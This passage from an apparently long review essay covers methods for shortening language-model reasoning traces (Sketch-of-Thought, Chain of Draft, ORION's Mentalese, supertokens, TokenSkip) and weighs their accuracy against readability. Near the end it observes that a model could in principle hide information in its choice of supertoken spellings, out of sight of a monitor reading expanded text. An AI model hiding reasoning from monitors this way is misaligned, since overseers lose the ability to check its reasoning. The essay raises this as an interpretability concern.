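The averages for the seven models, with the number of tokens in brackets, were:

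| Type of question | Ordinary English | Chain of Draft | Sketch-of-Thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 80.1% (220) | 69.2% (66) | 78.3% (78) |
| Common sense | 88.3% (193) | 86.2% (45) | 88.0% (39) |
| Logic | 65.1% (292) | 63.8% (58) | 63.2% (75) |
| Combining several facts | 77.4% (171) | 78.3% (49) | 80.3% (46) |
| Science | 90.2% (226) | 87.0% (48) | 88.1% (38) |
| Medicine | 67.8% (294) | 61.1% (60) | 65.8% (77) |
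| All questions | 78.1% (233) | 74.3% (54) | 77.3% (59) |

Some individual losses were larger than these averages. In mathematics, Llama 3.1 fell from 72.6% to 64.7%, Llama 3.2 lost six points and Claude lost three. The largest Qwen model dropped from 72.2% to 59.1% on PubMedQA, a set of yes, no or maybe questions about medical research, but lost nothing on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. On questions with images, accuracy rose by 6.6 points on one dataset and fell by 2.5 on another. Aytes and colleagues suspect that abstract sketches work poorly for questions about fine visual detail. Smaller differences mean little, because chance can easily move a score on 150 questions by two or three points.

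The token counts also include only what the model writes. The instructions for conceptual chaining run to more than 200 words before the examples, and the model has to read them with every question. Reading tokens costs less than writing them, but the shorthand saves an average of only 174 written tokens, so reading the prompt offsets part of the saving. On a trace of 20,000 tokens, the extra reading would hardly matter.

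### How much the symbols contribute

*Chain of Draft* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) shortens reasoning through brevity alone. The prompt asks the model to think step by step but to keep each step to a draft of at most five words, though nothing enforces the limit. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, GPT-4o scored 53.3% when it answered immediately, 95.4% with ordinary reasoning and 91.1% with drafts. The drafts kept about 90% of the accuracy gained from reasoning while using about a fifth of the tokens (44 instead of 205). On questions about sports, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's traces shrank from 189 tokens to 14, while its accuracy rose from 93.2% to 97.3%.

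Those results depend on showing the model a few drafts first. Without examples, Claude scored 65.5% on GSM8K with drafts, barely above the 61.9% it reached by answering immediately and far below its 90.4% with ordinary reasoning. Small models did poorly even with examples. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 70.7% to 52.5%. Xu and colleagues suspect that training data contain too few such drafts for models to write them well unaided. *Efficient Reasoning via Chain of Unconscious Thought* (2025) adds that a limit on each step may not save much if the model responds by writing more steps.

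In tests by Aytes and colleagues, Chain of Draft shortened traces by 77% and lost 3.9 points of accuracy, while Sketch-of-Thought shortened them by 75% and lost 0.8 points. Asking for brevity is therefore enough to shorten the traces this much, and something else in Sketch-of-Thought recovers about three points of accuracy.

The symbols may be responsible, but the two prompts also differ in other ways. Sketch-of-Thought gives the model detailed instructions and examples that match the type of question. Chain of Draft gives it one sentence and the same three examples every time. GPT-4o's score of 12% on PubMedQA with Chain of Draft also exaggerates the gap for that model. Random guessing among three options would give about 33%, so the low score probably came from the format of the answers, not the reasoning. That dataset accounts for 3.5 of the 6.2 points GPT-4o lost.

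The gap between the methods is widest in mathematics, at nine points, but Chain of Draft isn't really an alternative to symbols there. The arithmetic example in the original Chain of Draft paper is already an equation, "20 - x = 12; x = 20 - 12 = 8". Aytes and colleagues made new examples, and their illustration of Chain of Draft writes the numbers as words. Its trace for the marker problem mistakenly subtracts 12 instead of 10 and ends with "Forty-eight minus twelve", without the result. An equation would have made the model write the result, so later passes could use it. This may explain why equations work better than clipped prose on multi-step arithmetic, though one illustration can't establish it.

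Outside mathematics and medicine, the two methods are within about two points of each other. On logic questions, Chain of Draft was slightly more accurate and produced shorter output. Aytes and colleagues write that neither baseline ever beats their method on both accuracy and length, which is true of the overall averages but not of the logic results.

Sketch-of-Thought also compares all three styles on the same datasets, which is a fairer comparison because the three prompts are built alike. On simple arithmetic the styles scored between 92.0% and 93.7%, so the choice of notation hardly mattered. On common-sense questions, conceptual chaining scored 84.6% and chunked symbolism only 40.0%. The chunked symbolism traces averaged eight tokens, so a model apparently writes almost nothing when it has to use equations for everyday situations. On MedQA, expert lexicons scored 85.7%, conceptual chaining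 81.1% and chunked symbolism 73.1%. The largest Qwen model scored only 63.1% on MedQA in the main experiment, so these figures are useful only for comparing the styles with one another. Overall, an unsuitable notation seems to lower accuracy a lot, while a suitable one is only a little better than other kinds of terse writing.

Some of the successes may also be weak evidence about the notation, because the model hardly needed to write out its reasoning. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) finds that written reasoning helps most on mathematical and symbolic problems and does little or nothing on many others. Xu and colleagues account for this by reporting how well each model does when it answers immediately. The main comparison in *Sketch-of-Thought* has no such baseline, so it can't show whether writing 39 tokens of arrow notation helped a model answer a common-sense question or had no effect.

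### Notation as an aid to accuracy

Other researchers use symbols to make reasoning more precise, whether or not it gets shorter. *CoMAT* (Leang, Gema and Cohen, 2025) has a model translate a mathematical question into symbolic form and then work out the answer from that translation itself, without an outside solver. Across four models, this method beat ordinary reasoning on six of seven benchmarks, with gains of about 4.5% on two of them.

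*CoMAT* inserts a four-step symbolic stage between the question and the reasoning, so the notation adds to the trace instead of replacing it. For the pen shop, the model might first write a = 20, b = 10, p = 3 and r = (a + b)p, and only then calculate r. A person could check the formula before looking at any arithmetic. Leang and colleagues conclude that their method "ensures faithfulness and verifiability". Verifiability is a reasonable claim, since anyone can check whether the answer follows from the formula, but the claim about faithfulness is too strong because a correct derivation doesn't prove that the model used it to reach its answer.

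Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2025), in *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning*, make a lighter change by adding simple symbols to the prompt's worked examples so that each inference follows a consistent pattern. This significantly outperformed ordinary reasoning on three of four logic datasets. The improvement fits the idea that marking the structure of an argument helps a model keep track of many rules. By contrast, the arrows between keywords in *Sketch-of-Thought* show that two terms are connected but not which rule connects them, and on logic problems they did slightly worse than both English and plain drafts.

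### Models that already reason at length

The models in *Sketch-of-Thought* and *Chain of Draft* date from 2024, and their ordinary traces are only a few hundred tokens long. Reinforcement learning trains newer models to write thousands of tokens, in which they try approaches, check results and start again. A short prompt has much less influence on this behavior.

*Beyond Model Scaling* (2026) reports a simple version of the test, a request to think concisely, on a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length. With the request, the average length on GSM8K fell from 1,291 tokens to 442. On MATH500, a set of harder problems, it fell only 8%, from 1,723 to 1,588. Reductions on other hard benchmarks ranged from 9% on graduate-level science questions to 49% on one year's problems from a mathematics competition. Accuracy didn't fall on any of the six benchmarks. But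 even the shortened GSM8K traces were about twice as long as GPT-4o's ordinary ones and ten times as long as its drafts.

Asking for brevity thus seems to remove padding from easy problems but to have less effect where the traces are longest and most expensive. Asking for symbols might work better than asking for concision, but no one seems to have directly replicated *Sketch-of-Thought* on such a model. *Thinking with Reasoning Skills* (2026) uses Chain of Draft as a baseline, but without worked examples in the prompt, the condition in which Xu and colleagues found it weakest.

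The closest successor, *SketchThinker-R1* (2026), trains the sketch style into a model that reads images and text. It reports higher accuracy with fewer tokens than the prompting methods it tests. One of these, Chain of Draft, roughly halved the length of traces but lowered accuracy from 26.9% to 22.7% on a set of visual mathematics problems. The ordinary traces in that comparison average fewer than 200 tokens, so the result doesn't show how Chain of Draft would affect much longer ones.

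### Readers and expert abbreviations

Aytes and colleagues describe their traces as "both concise and interpretable", but they measured only accuracy and length. Nine people sorted 30 questions into the three styles to check GPT-4o's labels, but they didn't have to follow a trace or find a mistake in one. Xu and colleagues likewise say that drafts remain transparent, and report accuracy, tokens and waiting time. Leang and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues also support their methods mainly with benchmark accuracy, which doesn't measure whether a notation is clear to people.

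One of the published examples shows what a reader may lose when a model writes in shorthand. The question is whether the green parts of a living thing absorb carbon dioxide, light, oxygen or water. The sketch takes 26 tokens and goes from green parts to chloroplasts to absorbing light. In the English trace, which takes 206 tokens, the model considers each option in turn and concludes that carbon dioxide is the best choice. The answer printed below it is light, so a reader can see that something is wrong. The sketch gives the right answer but no reason for rejecting carbon dioxide, so a reader couldn't tell whether the model had considered it.

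Expert lexicons are the hardest to read because their abbreviations make sense only to people who know the field. A doctor knows that a STEMI is a kind of heart attack, but the trace in the earlier table expands it only to "ST-Elevation MI", which leaves an outsider with another abbreviation. The trace also ends at the statement that MONA includes aspirin, so the reader has to remember the allergy from the question and draw the conclusion.

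That example is still fairly easy for outsiders to read, because most of the trace spells out abbreviations from the question. An actual output about eye surgery is much harder, with lines such as "Cohesive Tensile Strength → PRK, ASA > SBK > LASIK", which ranks surgical procedures by how strong the cornea is afterwards. Earlier in the same trace, an arrow links SBK to its full name. So the arrow sometimes means "stands for" and sometimes introduces a ranking, and in the Seoul example it means "is the capital of" and then "uses as its currency". A reader has to know the subject, not just the notation, to guess which meaning applies.

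A glossary would help only if each abbreviation had one meaning. In the eye surgery trace, ASA stands for advanced surface ablation, but doctors also use ASA for aspirin, which is what it could mean in the trace about the heart patient. A reviewer would need to know the field as well as the notation, and a company that monitors traces on every subject would need reviewers from many fields or have to rely on another model. Aytes and colleagues urge caution in healthcare and law, where people may need to see every step of the reasoning. In their tests, nearly all the questions that the router sent to expert lexicons were medical.

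## ORION: training a model to reason in a compact symbolic language

*ORION* (Tanmay, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) retrains small models to reason in a symbolic format with its own grammar, whereas prompted shorthand such as Sketch-of-Thought leaves the model's weights unchanged. ORION is the closest existing system to the proposed dense notation, though its format is designed for mathematics.

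Tanmay and colleagues call the format Mentalese, after the language-of-thought hypothesis, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor set out in 1975. It holds that people think in an inner language of symbols rather than a spoken language such as English. The symbols combine by rules, as words do in a sentence, so a limited stock of them can express any number of thoughts. The hypothesis is about human minds and doesn't predict that a language model will reason well in any particular notation.

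### Operators and grammar

A Mentalese trace is a sequence of steps. Each step has an operator, a colon, an expression and a semicolon. The paper's examples of operators are SET, EQ, CASE, SOLVE, CALC, DIFF and ANS. Expressions combine variables, numbers and functions such as abs, the absolute value. A valid trace ends with exactly one ANS step, which gives the answer. The rules forbid natural language and redundancy, and they require every step to be necessary. The pen shop might look like this:

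```
SUM: n = 20 + 10 = 30;
CALC: r = 30 * 3 = 90;
ANS: 90;
```

That is about 25 tokens, compared with about 65 in English and 11 for the two bare equations. The tokens beyond the equations are labels, variable names and a repeated answer.

A problem from the training data shows the format at work. The trace starts by defining the dimensions of a pane in terms of x, and the rest is on the right:

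| Question, paraphrased | Trace |
|---|---|
| A square window has 8 identical panes. The height and width of each pane are in the ratio 5 to 2. Borders 2 inches wide run around the panes and between them. How long is one side of the window? | ROWS: 2;<br>COLS: 4;<br>HEIGHT_PANES: 2 · 5x = 10x;<br>WIDTH_PANES: 4 · 2x = 8x;<br>HEIGHT_BORDERS: 3 · 2 = 6;<br>WIDTH_BORDERS: 5 · 2 = 10;<br>TOTAL_HEIGHT: 10x + 6;<br>TOTAL_WIDTH: 8x + 10;<br>EQ: 10x + 6 = 8x + 10;<br>SOLVE: x = 2;<br>WINDOW_SIDE: 10 · 2 + 6 = 26;<br>ANS: 26 |

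Anyone who has the question can follow most of this trace, largely because labels like HEIGHT_BORDERS are English words. But those labels don't strictly fit the grammar, whose definition calls for a finite set of operators. HEIGHT_BORDERS names a quantity rather than an operation, and the model that wrote the trace made up the name for this problem.

The trace also omits the one argument the solution needs. It puts the eight panes in two rows of four without ruling out a single row or four rows of two. Readers have to work out for themselves that the other arrangements are impossible because x would have to be negative.

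The example in the paper's definition of the format is harder to read. It begins with "SET: w;" and "EQ: abs(180 - 5.5*w) = 110;", with no explanation of w. The numbers fit a question about the hands of a clock, since the angle between them changes by 5.5 degrees a minute, but a reader without the question would have to guess that.

Tanmay and colleagues define a valid trace as executable, but the paper doesn't specify what each operator does, so anyone writing software to run the traces would first have to decide what each one means.

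### Learning the format from examples

Training started with about 40,000 competition-style mathematics problems. Tanmay and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 each question and its answer, and asked it to write a detailed solution and compress it into Mentalese. The only curation they describe is removing 65 malformed traces. Because GPT-4.1 had the answer from the start, a well-formed trace could contain a bad step and still reach the right answer.

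In the supervised stage, the models learned to reproduce these traces, followed by the answer in a box. Tanmay and colleagues started with two 1.5-billion-parameter models. One is a small version of DeepSeek-R1. The other, DeepScaleR, is stronger because it has had more reinforcement learning on mathematics.

This stage made the traces extremely short and the models much less accurate. DeepScaleR's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 49% to 14%, and its average output fell from 4,678 tokens to 121. Tanmay and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the format's single line of steps. The original models often write "wait" or "but" and then revise their work, and Mentalese has no way to express such revisions.

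### The length reward

Reinforcement learning was supposed to recover the accuracy. For each question the model writes 16 answers, and a program called a verifier compares the boxed answer with the correct one. The basic method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then scores each answer relative to the others in its group. The paper's own addition, Shorter Length Preference Optimization (SLPO), gives a bonus to short correct answers. When a group has at least two correct answers of different lengths, the reward is:

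R = c + α · (L_max − L) / (L_max − L_min)

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and L is the answer's length in tokens. L_min and L_max are the lengths of the shortest and longest correct answers in the group. The constant α, which Tanmay and colleagues set to 0.1, controls the size of the bonus. If only one answer is correct, or all the correct answers have the same length, each correct answer earns 1. If no answer is correct, all earn 0.

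Suppose the correct answers in a group range from 200 to 1,000 tokens. The shortest earns 1 + 0.1 × 800/800 = 1.1, and the longest earns 1 + 0.1 × 0/800 = 1.0. A correct answer of 600 tokens earns 1.05.

As printed, the formula also gives the bonus to wrong answers. If the correct answers ran from 980 to 1,000 tokens, a wrong answer of 100 tokens would earn 0.1 × 900/20 = 4.5, far more than any correct one. According to the paper's text, only correct answers get the bonus, so the error is probably in the printed formula, not the training code.

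The effect of a 0.1 length bonus depends on the other rewards in the group, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. In a group with eight correct answers, eight wrong ones and no length bonus, the correct answers score +1 and the wrong ones −1. With the bonus, if all 16 answers are correct, eight at 200 tokens and eight at 1,000, the average reward is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the short answers score +1 and the long ones −1. If SLPO's rewards go through this calculation, as the paper implies, training discourages a long correct answer to an easy question as strongly as it discourages a wrong answer to a harder one.

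The results on MATH, the easiest of the six benchmarks for these models, fit this. The DeepSeek version trained with SLPO wrote an average of 68 tokens and scored 61%, while the version trained without the length bonus wrote 301 and scored 75%. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025), a study of length penalties on models of similar size, similarly finds that accuracy collapses once answers become shorter than the model can manage.

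### Accuracy and savings

According to the abstract, ORION models use 4 to 16 times fewer tokens than the DeepSeek model, with up to 5 times lower latency and 7 to 9 times lower training cost, while keeping 90 to 98% of baseline accuracy. The table shows the main results. Its averages are calculated from the paper's rounded scores for all six benchmarks. AIME is a hard American math competition with 30 problems a year.

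| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH | Average of six | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, original | 19% | 20% | 77% | 37.5% | 5,794 |
| After Mentalese examples | 0.4% | 1% | 38% | 13.2% | 158 |
| Then GRPO | 20% | 13% | 75% | 36.8% | 435 |
| Then SLPO instead | 23% | 16% | 61% | 32.3% | 468 |
| DeepScaleR, original | 36% | 27% | 86% | 48.7% | 4,678 |
| After Mentalese examples | 1% | 1% | 40% | 13.5% | 121 |
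| Then GRPO | 19% | 12% | 77% | 37.3% | 443 |
| Then SLPO instead | 24% | 21% | 81% | 43.0% | 850 |
| DeepScaleR with SLPO, no Mentalese | 33% | 23% | 83% | 46.7% | 2,129 |

The DeepSeek version trained with GRPO best supports the headline claim, keeping 98% of the original's average accuracy with a thirteenth of the tokens. But the paper measures every model against DeepSeek, even those that started from the stronger DeepScaleR. Compared with DeepScaleR, the SLPO version of those models keeps 88% of the accuracy and the GRPO version 77%. The paper also claims that ORION beats GPT-4o, which averages 39.5% on these benchmarks, but DeepScaleR already beat GPT-4o by a wider margin before its reasoning was compressed.

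The averages also don't show that the losses were larger on harder problems. With SLPO, DeepScaleR lost 5 of its 86 points on MATH but 12 of its 36 points on AIME 2024, where it went from solving about 11 of the 30 problems to about 7. With GRPO it solved fewer than 6. A user who mostly asks routine questions would hardly notice the loss, but someone who relies on the model for its hardest reasoning would see it solve at least a third fewer problems. Part of the cause may be the limit on output during training, which was 2,000 tokens for SLPO and 1,000 for GRPO, because a solution that needed more could never earn a reward.

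AlexWortega's personal project *llm-cipher-reasoning* found a similar pattern in a 4-billion-parameter model. One version trained to be terse scored 93.0% on GSM8K with 70 tokens, compared with 94.0% and 210 tokens for the model without this training. On AIME 2026, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 13.3%. Several attempts to preserve accuracy on hard problems, such as removing the pressure to be brief on questions the model got wrong, recovered only part of the loss.

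ORION's baselines also need a correction because the evaluation cut every response off at about 8,000 tokens. The DeepSeek model averaged 7,481 tokens on AIME 2024, so many of its attempts must have reached the limit. In *Leash* (2025), another study of length penalties, the same model averaged 16,900 tokens on AIME before training. With a higher limit, ORION's compression ratio on these problems would be larger, but the original model would probably also score higher, so ORION would retain a smaller share of the original model's accuracy.

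ORION's accuracy held up on three tests outside mathematics, but on two of them the original DeepSeek model had scored only slightly above chance. It scored 31% on GPQA, a set of science questions where guessing among four options gives 25%, and 24% on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, where guessing among five gives 20%. The third test, a broad set of knowledge questions, is better evidence. The GRPO version scored 46% on it with 166 tokens, while the DeepSeek model scored 45% with 710.

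Reinforcement learning on the original models took five to six days, mostly spent generating long traces, and on DeepScaleR it became unstable after about 300 steps. Models that had first learned Mentalese trained faster and stayed stable, which makes training cheaper for developers. But teaching the models any other style with short traces first would presumably have saved much of the same time.

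Tanmay and colleagues expect terse reasoning to be especially useful for agents. AlexWortega's results are a reason for caution here too. A Chain of Draft prompt reduced an agent's output per call by 78%, but the agent took six times as many turns and used far more tokens overall.

### The notation after reinforcement learning

The paper describes Mentalese as faithful and interpretable but tests neither claim. It includes no experiment in which people follow a trace or find an error in one, or in which a monitor reads the traces. The paper uses "faithfulness" to mean that each step is necessary and sufficient for the solution. GPT-4.1 was instructed to meet this standard, but the paper does not show whether it holds for what ORION's models compute.

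The appendix shows how several models answered the same question, which asks for the smallest positive cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers. The answer is 27.

| Model | Tokens | How the reasoning starts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, original | 1,512 | "Okay, so I need to find the smallest positive perfect cube" |
| After Mentalese examples | 122 | SET:n;SUM:n+(n+1)+(n+2)=3n+3;EQ:3n+3=k^3; |
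| Then GRPO | 236 | "Let's denote the three consecutive integers as n-1, n, n+1." |
| Then SLPO instead | 351 | "Given: Find the smallest positive perfect cube" |

After reinforcement learning, both models answer this question in short English with equations instead of Mentalese. The GRPO version makes a mistake, writes "Wait, no" and corrects it, which the rule against redundancy would forbid. This is only one question, and the paper doesn't report how often the final models' traces follow the grammar. Still, the example conflicts with the paper's account, in which the models recover their accuracy while using the compact format.

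When Tanmay and colleagues allowed 4,000 or 8,000 tokens during training, they noticed that the models drifted back to verbose reasoning. They suggest that long traces sometimes reached the right answer and earned a reward, which steered the models away from Mentalese. They believe lower limits solved this, but the appendix suggests that those limits kept the traces short without keeping them in Mentalese.

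The reward for brevity can't be the whole explanation, because the GRPO version had no length bonus and also switched to English. The reward for correct answers is the more likely cause. These models had learned to solve problems in English and were poor at solving them in Mentalese, so answers that slipped into English would have received more reward. A length bonus doesn't counteract this, since it depends only on the number of tokens. It might even discourage Mentalese grammar, because every SOLVE or semicolon adds a token and brings no reward by itself. The training objective included a penalty for moving away from the model that had learned Mentalese, but its weight was only 0.001.

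A model keeps using a format longer if it fails without it. *InftyThink+* (2026) describes a system that reasons in rounds, with software extracting a summary from each round and passing it to the next. If the model breaks the format, the software can't find the summary, the process stops and the model earns little or no reward. The system therefore needs no separate reward for correct formatting. ORION's verifier, by contrast, checks only the boxed answer, so a model loses no reward by abandoning the grammar.

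Withholding the reward from traces that a parser rejects would change that, but *InftyThink+* warns that an explicit format reward may teach a model to fill in a template without reasoning any better. A model could pass the parser by writing well-formed steps that have little to do with its answer. A stricter check would execute each step and test whether the answer follows, but the operators would need exact meanings.

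The switch to English probably makes the final traces easier for people to read. In the cube problem, the Mentalese trace uses the same operator to introduce a variable ("SET:n") and to record a deduction ("SET:k=3m"). The second step follows because a cube divisible by 3 must have a root divisible by 3, but it looks like a choice. The SLPO version gives the requirement that k be divisible by 3 in words, and ends with a check that 8, 9 and 10 add up to 27. It uses nearly three times as many tokens as the Mentalese trace but less than a quarter of what DeepScaleR used.

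### Whether a designed notation is needed

If a model trained on Mentalese ends up writing terse English, training it on Mentalese first may be unnecessary. The best evidence that this step helps is a comparison with L1-Max, a version of DeepScaleR that other researchers had trained to keep within a token budget. L1-Max averaged 24.5% on the six benchmarks with 304 tokens, while ORION's GRPO version averaged 37.3% with 443. But the two models differ in training as well as in starting style, and 139 extra tokens matter at these lengths. A fairer test would be to train one copy of a model on Mentalese and another on short English solutions, then give both the same reinforcement learning.

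*Reimagining Chain-of-Thought* reports a small experiment that comes close to that test. Its author, zxsimon, trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on two invented notations and on ordinary text. One notation, Cipher, replaces words with Greek letters. In the other, State Machine, a sum looks like "S0[48] → S1[÷2=24] → S2[48⊕24=72]✓". For GSM8K, the ordinary text was the short solutions that come with the dataset. zxsimon then trained all three versions by reinforcement learning with a steep length penalty, under which a correct GSM8K answer of 300 tokens earned no more reward than a wrong one. The second benchmark, DROP, covers reading comprehension.

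| Style of trace | GSM8K accuracy (tokens) | DROP score (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 90.2% (57) | 72.8 (55) |
| Cipher | 84.1% (44) | 72.1 (32) |
| State Machine | 87.1% (57) | 71.2 (46) |

On arithmetic, ordinary text was as short as State Machine and three points more accurate. In one case the model trained on ordinary text wrote only "20+10=30, 30*3=90", the same bare equations as the shortest version of the pen shop trace. For school arithmetic, a length penalty and a set of short examples did as well as a designed notation. Cipher saved tokens, especially in reading comprehension, where it used 40% fewer at almost the same score. These tasks are easy for a model of this size, and a notation might matter more on problems that take thousands of tokens.

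A model card on the hosting site FriendliAI describes an even simpler route. Its developers taught a model with 0.6 billion parameters to track the values of five variables through 14 operations, writing every step in full English. They then rewarded correct answers and gradually reduced the number of tokens the model could use without a penalty. An earlier attempt with a fixed penalty had no effect. As the allowance shrank, the traces shortened from about 784 tokens to 314, and the model began to write lines like "r2 += 1 -> r2 = 1 + 1 = 2". When the developers forced it to answer without a trace, accuracy fell from about 80% to about 5%, so the model needed the shorthand to get the answer. ORION's paper doesn't report a similar test.

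Nobody designed that arrow notation, but it is about as readable as Mentalese and serves much the same purpose. It also stayed close to what the model had learned in English. When AlexWortega rewarded a model directly for using an unfamiliar cipher, the measured rate of use rose only to 6.4%, compared with 3.3% from noise alone.

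## Supertokens: shorthand that expands back into English

A trace can also get shorter without any change to its wording if the model divides the text into fewer tokens. Reasoning models constantly repeat phrases such as "Let's check" and "Wait, hold on", each of which takes several tokens. *Shorthand for Thought* (Zhao, Land and colleagues, 2026) gives each of the most common phrases a single token, called a supertoken, and trains the model to use it. *Token Sugar* does much the same for patterns in program code. Each supertoken stands for one fixed string, so software can restore the exact English text.

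### How predictable a trace is

Zhao and colleagues divide the tokens in a trace into structural tokens, which belong to stock phrases that organise the argument, and organic tokens, which carry the content of the particular problem. In the pen trace, ", which gives" is structural and "30" is organic.

They compare the two kinds by their entropy, which is the model's uncertainty about the next token, measured in bits. Each possible next token with probability p contributes p·log₂(1/p), and the entropy is the sum. Two examples with invented probabilities:

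| Text so far | Possible next tokens | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait, hold" | "on" at 99%, one other at 1% | 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64 ≈ 0.08 bits |
| "The total is" | four numbers at 25% each | 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2 bits |

The model runs a full forward pass in both cases, although in the first there is almost nothing left to decide.

In 10,000 traces from QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, the tokens that complete a supertoken phrase averaged 1.03 bits of entropy, compared with 1.27 bits for tokens outside those phrases. This gap is small for a theory that divides tokens into two kinds, and it means that most problem-specific content is nearly as predictable as the stock phrases. The gap widens for long phrases. The later tokens had 79% less entropy than ordinary text in phrases of 16 tokens or more, but no less in three-token phrases.

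### Building a supertoken

The merging works as in an ordinary tokenizer, except that it can also join words across a space:

| Step | "Let's check" as tokens | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Original vocabulary | Let + 's + check | 3 |
| Join "Let" and "'s" | Let's + check | 2 |
| Join "Let's" and "check" | Let's check | 1 |

The software repeatedly counts the pairs of adjacent tokens in the model's own traces and joins the most frequent pair. A filter admits only a few patterns, such as capitalised openings and words after a comma, so "is the" doesn't qualify despite being very common. Zhao and colleagues keep the 250 most frequent results. They select phrases by frequency and the filter, and use entropy measurements only to check the selection afterwards, although they call the supertokens entropy-guided.

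Most of the 250 supertokens are more ordinary than "Wait, hold on". By the paper's classification, 124 are connectives such as ", so" and 36 are digits or single-letter variables. Only 16 mark backtracking, 12 express doubt and 12 check a result.

The vector for each new token starts as the average of the vectors for the tokens it replaces. Fine-tuning on about 114,000 examples then adjusts the new vectors and four of the model's layers. Training only the new vectors lowered QwQ's accuracy on MATH-500 from 80.6% to 71.4% and made its traces longer.

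### Savings and accuracy

Zhao and colleagues tested three models on five mathematics benchmarks: two years of AIME, MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench. The averages were:

| Model | Tokens before | Tokens after | Compression ratio | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 10,046 | 9,379 | 1.07 | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11,638 | 10,910 | 1.07 | 72.7% | 73.0% |
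| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 6,541 | 5,789 | 1.13 | 56.4% | 55.9% |

The overall saving is 8.1%, or a compression ratio of about 1.09. The pen trace would shrink by a similar proportion, from about 65 tokens to 60, if ", and", ", which", ", so" and "The answer is" each took one token.

The evidence that accuracy survives is weaker than the averages suggest. Of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, three stayed demonstrably within two points of the original accuracy, and 11 were too noisy to tell. In the remaining one, the DeepSeek model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 78.1% to 74.8%. Zhao and colleagues don't identify the cause, but most of the loss probably came from fine-tuning, because the same model scored 75.2% in a control experiment that fine-tuned it on the same data without supertokens. The control also left the length of traces almost unchanged, which is good evidence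 that the new vocabulary is what shortened them in the main experiment.

### What exact restoration guarantees

Supertokens are lossless, meaning the original text can be rebuilt exactly, so a person reads the same English and has no notation to learn. A monitor can also read the expanded text, whatever its own vocabulary. But the expanded trace is as long as the original, so it takes just as long to read.

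The guarantee covers the text the model writes, but training may change how much it writes. On OlympiadBench, 11.4% of the DeepSeek model's tokens were supertokens. Each one replaces at least two old tokens, so the same text should have taken about 10% fewer tokens. But the average only fell from 6,373 to 6,370 tokens, so the model must have written roughly 11% more text. Models trained with LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning, used supertokens just as often, but their traces were also mostly no shorter than before.

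Expansion also hides whether the model wrote a phrase like "Let's check" as one token or as three, since both expand to the same words. In principle, a model could use that choice to carry information that someone reading the expanded text wouldn't see. There is no sign that any of these models did so, and a monitor with access to the original tokens could look for it.

### Why the saving is small

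The merged phrases cover about 15.2% of the tokens in QwQ's traces. About 7.0% are the first tokens of phrases and 8.2% are the tokens that complete them, so the average phrase is just over two tokens long. Each supertoken still takes up one token, so re-encoding the same text can remove at most 8.2% of the tokens. Zhao and colleagues calculate a theoretical ceiling of 14.3%, but that figure also counts most of the first tokens as savings. When they applied the vocabulary to existing traces, it saved 7.6%.

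Entropy alone would allow far more compression. The average token in these traces carries about 1.2 bits, while a vocabulary of some 150,000 tokens allows 17.2, so a perfect code could make the traces about 14 times shorter. The traces are even more redundant than the book prose discussed earlier, but most of that redundancy depends on context. After "20 + 10 =", for example, the next token is almost certainly "30". A fixed dictionary can't exploit this kind of predictability, because it can only shorten wording that recurs exactly. Decoding a trace that left out everything predictable would require running the model that wrote it.

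A bigger dictionary helps less than one might expect. A vocabulary with 1,000 unfiltered merges would have saved 17.7% on existing traces, but the model trained on it wrote 25% more and its accuracy fell from 63% to 40%, because it split probability between two spellings of the same text. With a looser filter, the saving rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%, while the loss of accuracy grew from 0.6 to 1.4 points.

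### Methods that delete or rewrite text

Larger savings require changing the text. *TokenSkip* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025) deletes the tokens that a classifier scores as least important, then trains the model on the pruned traces. In one example, the problem is to find Leo's age, given that Deanna is 26, Marcus is five years younger than Deanna, and Leo is twice as old as Marcus. Part of the pruned trace reads "Deanna 26 Marcus five younger 26 - 5 21".

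Xia and colleagues argue that such traces remain interpretable because a language model can restore the full reasoning. In their demonstration, however, the restored trace contains formulas such as M = D − 5 that the original never used. This is harmless here because the restored trace is a good paraphrase of a simple sum. But a model fills gaps with what seems most plausible. If the deleted words had expressed a doubt or a strange motive, the restored trace could make more sense than the original, and a reader would be unable to tell.

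*R1-Compress* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) rewrites traces instead. It divides each trace into chunks, usually of a paragraph or more, and has a language model write eight shorter versions of each. It discards the longest versions, and a second model picks the remaining one that follows most naturally from the text so far. The result reads as normal prose but loses the original wording.

*Towards Efficient Large Language Reasoning Models via Extreme-Ratio Chain-of-Thought Compression* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) returns to deletion but treats each formula as a single unit, so the software never cuts one in half. Its system, Extra-CoT, then uses reinforcement learning to reward correct answers from very short traces.

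Some of the best results for each method, next to one for supertokens, are:

| Method | Model and benchmark | Tokens | Accuracy | Exactly reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenSkip | Qwen2.5-14B, GSM8K | 313 → 181 | fell by less than 0.4 points | No |
| R1-Compress | Qwen2.5-32B, MATH-500 | 3,147 → 2,661 | 93.0% → 92.4% | No |
| Extra-CoT | Qwen3-1.7B, MATH-500 | 1,675 → 452 | 64.2% → 64.8% | No |
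| Supertokens | QwQ-32B, MATH-500 | 4,441 → 4,183 | 80.6% → 80.5% | Yes |

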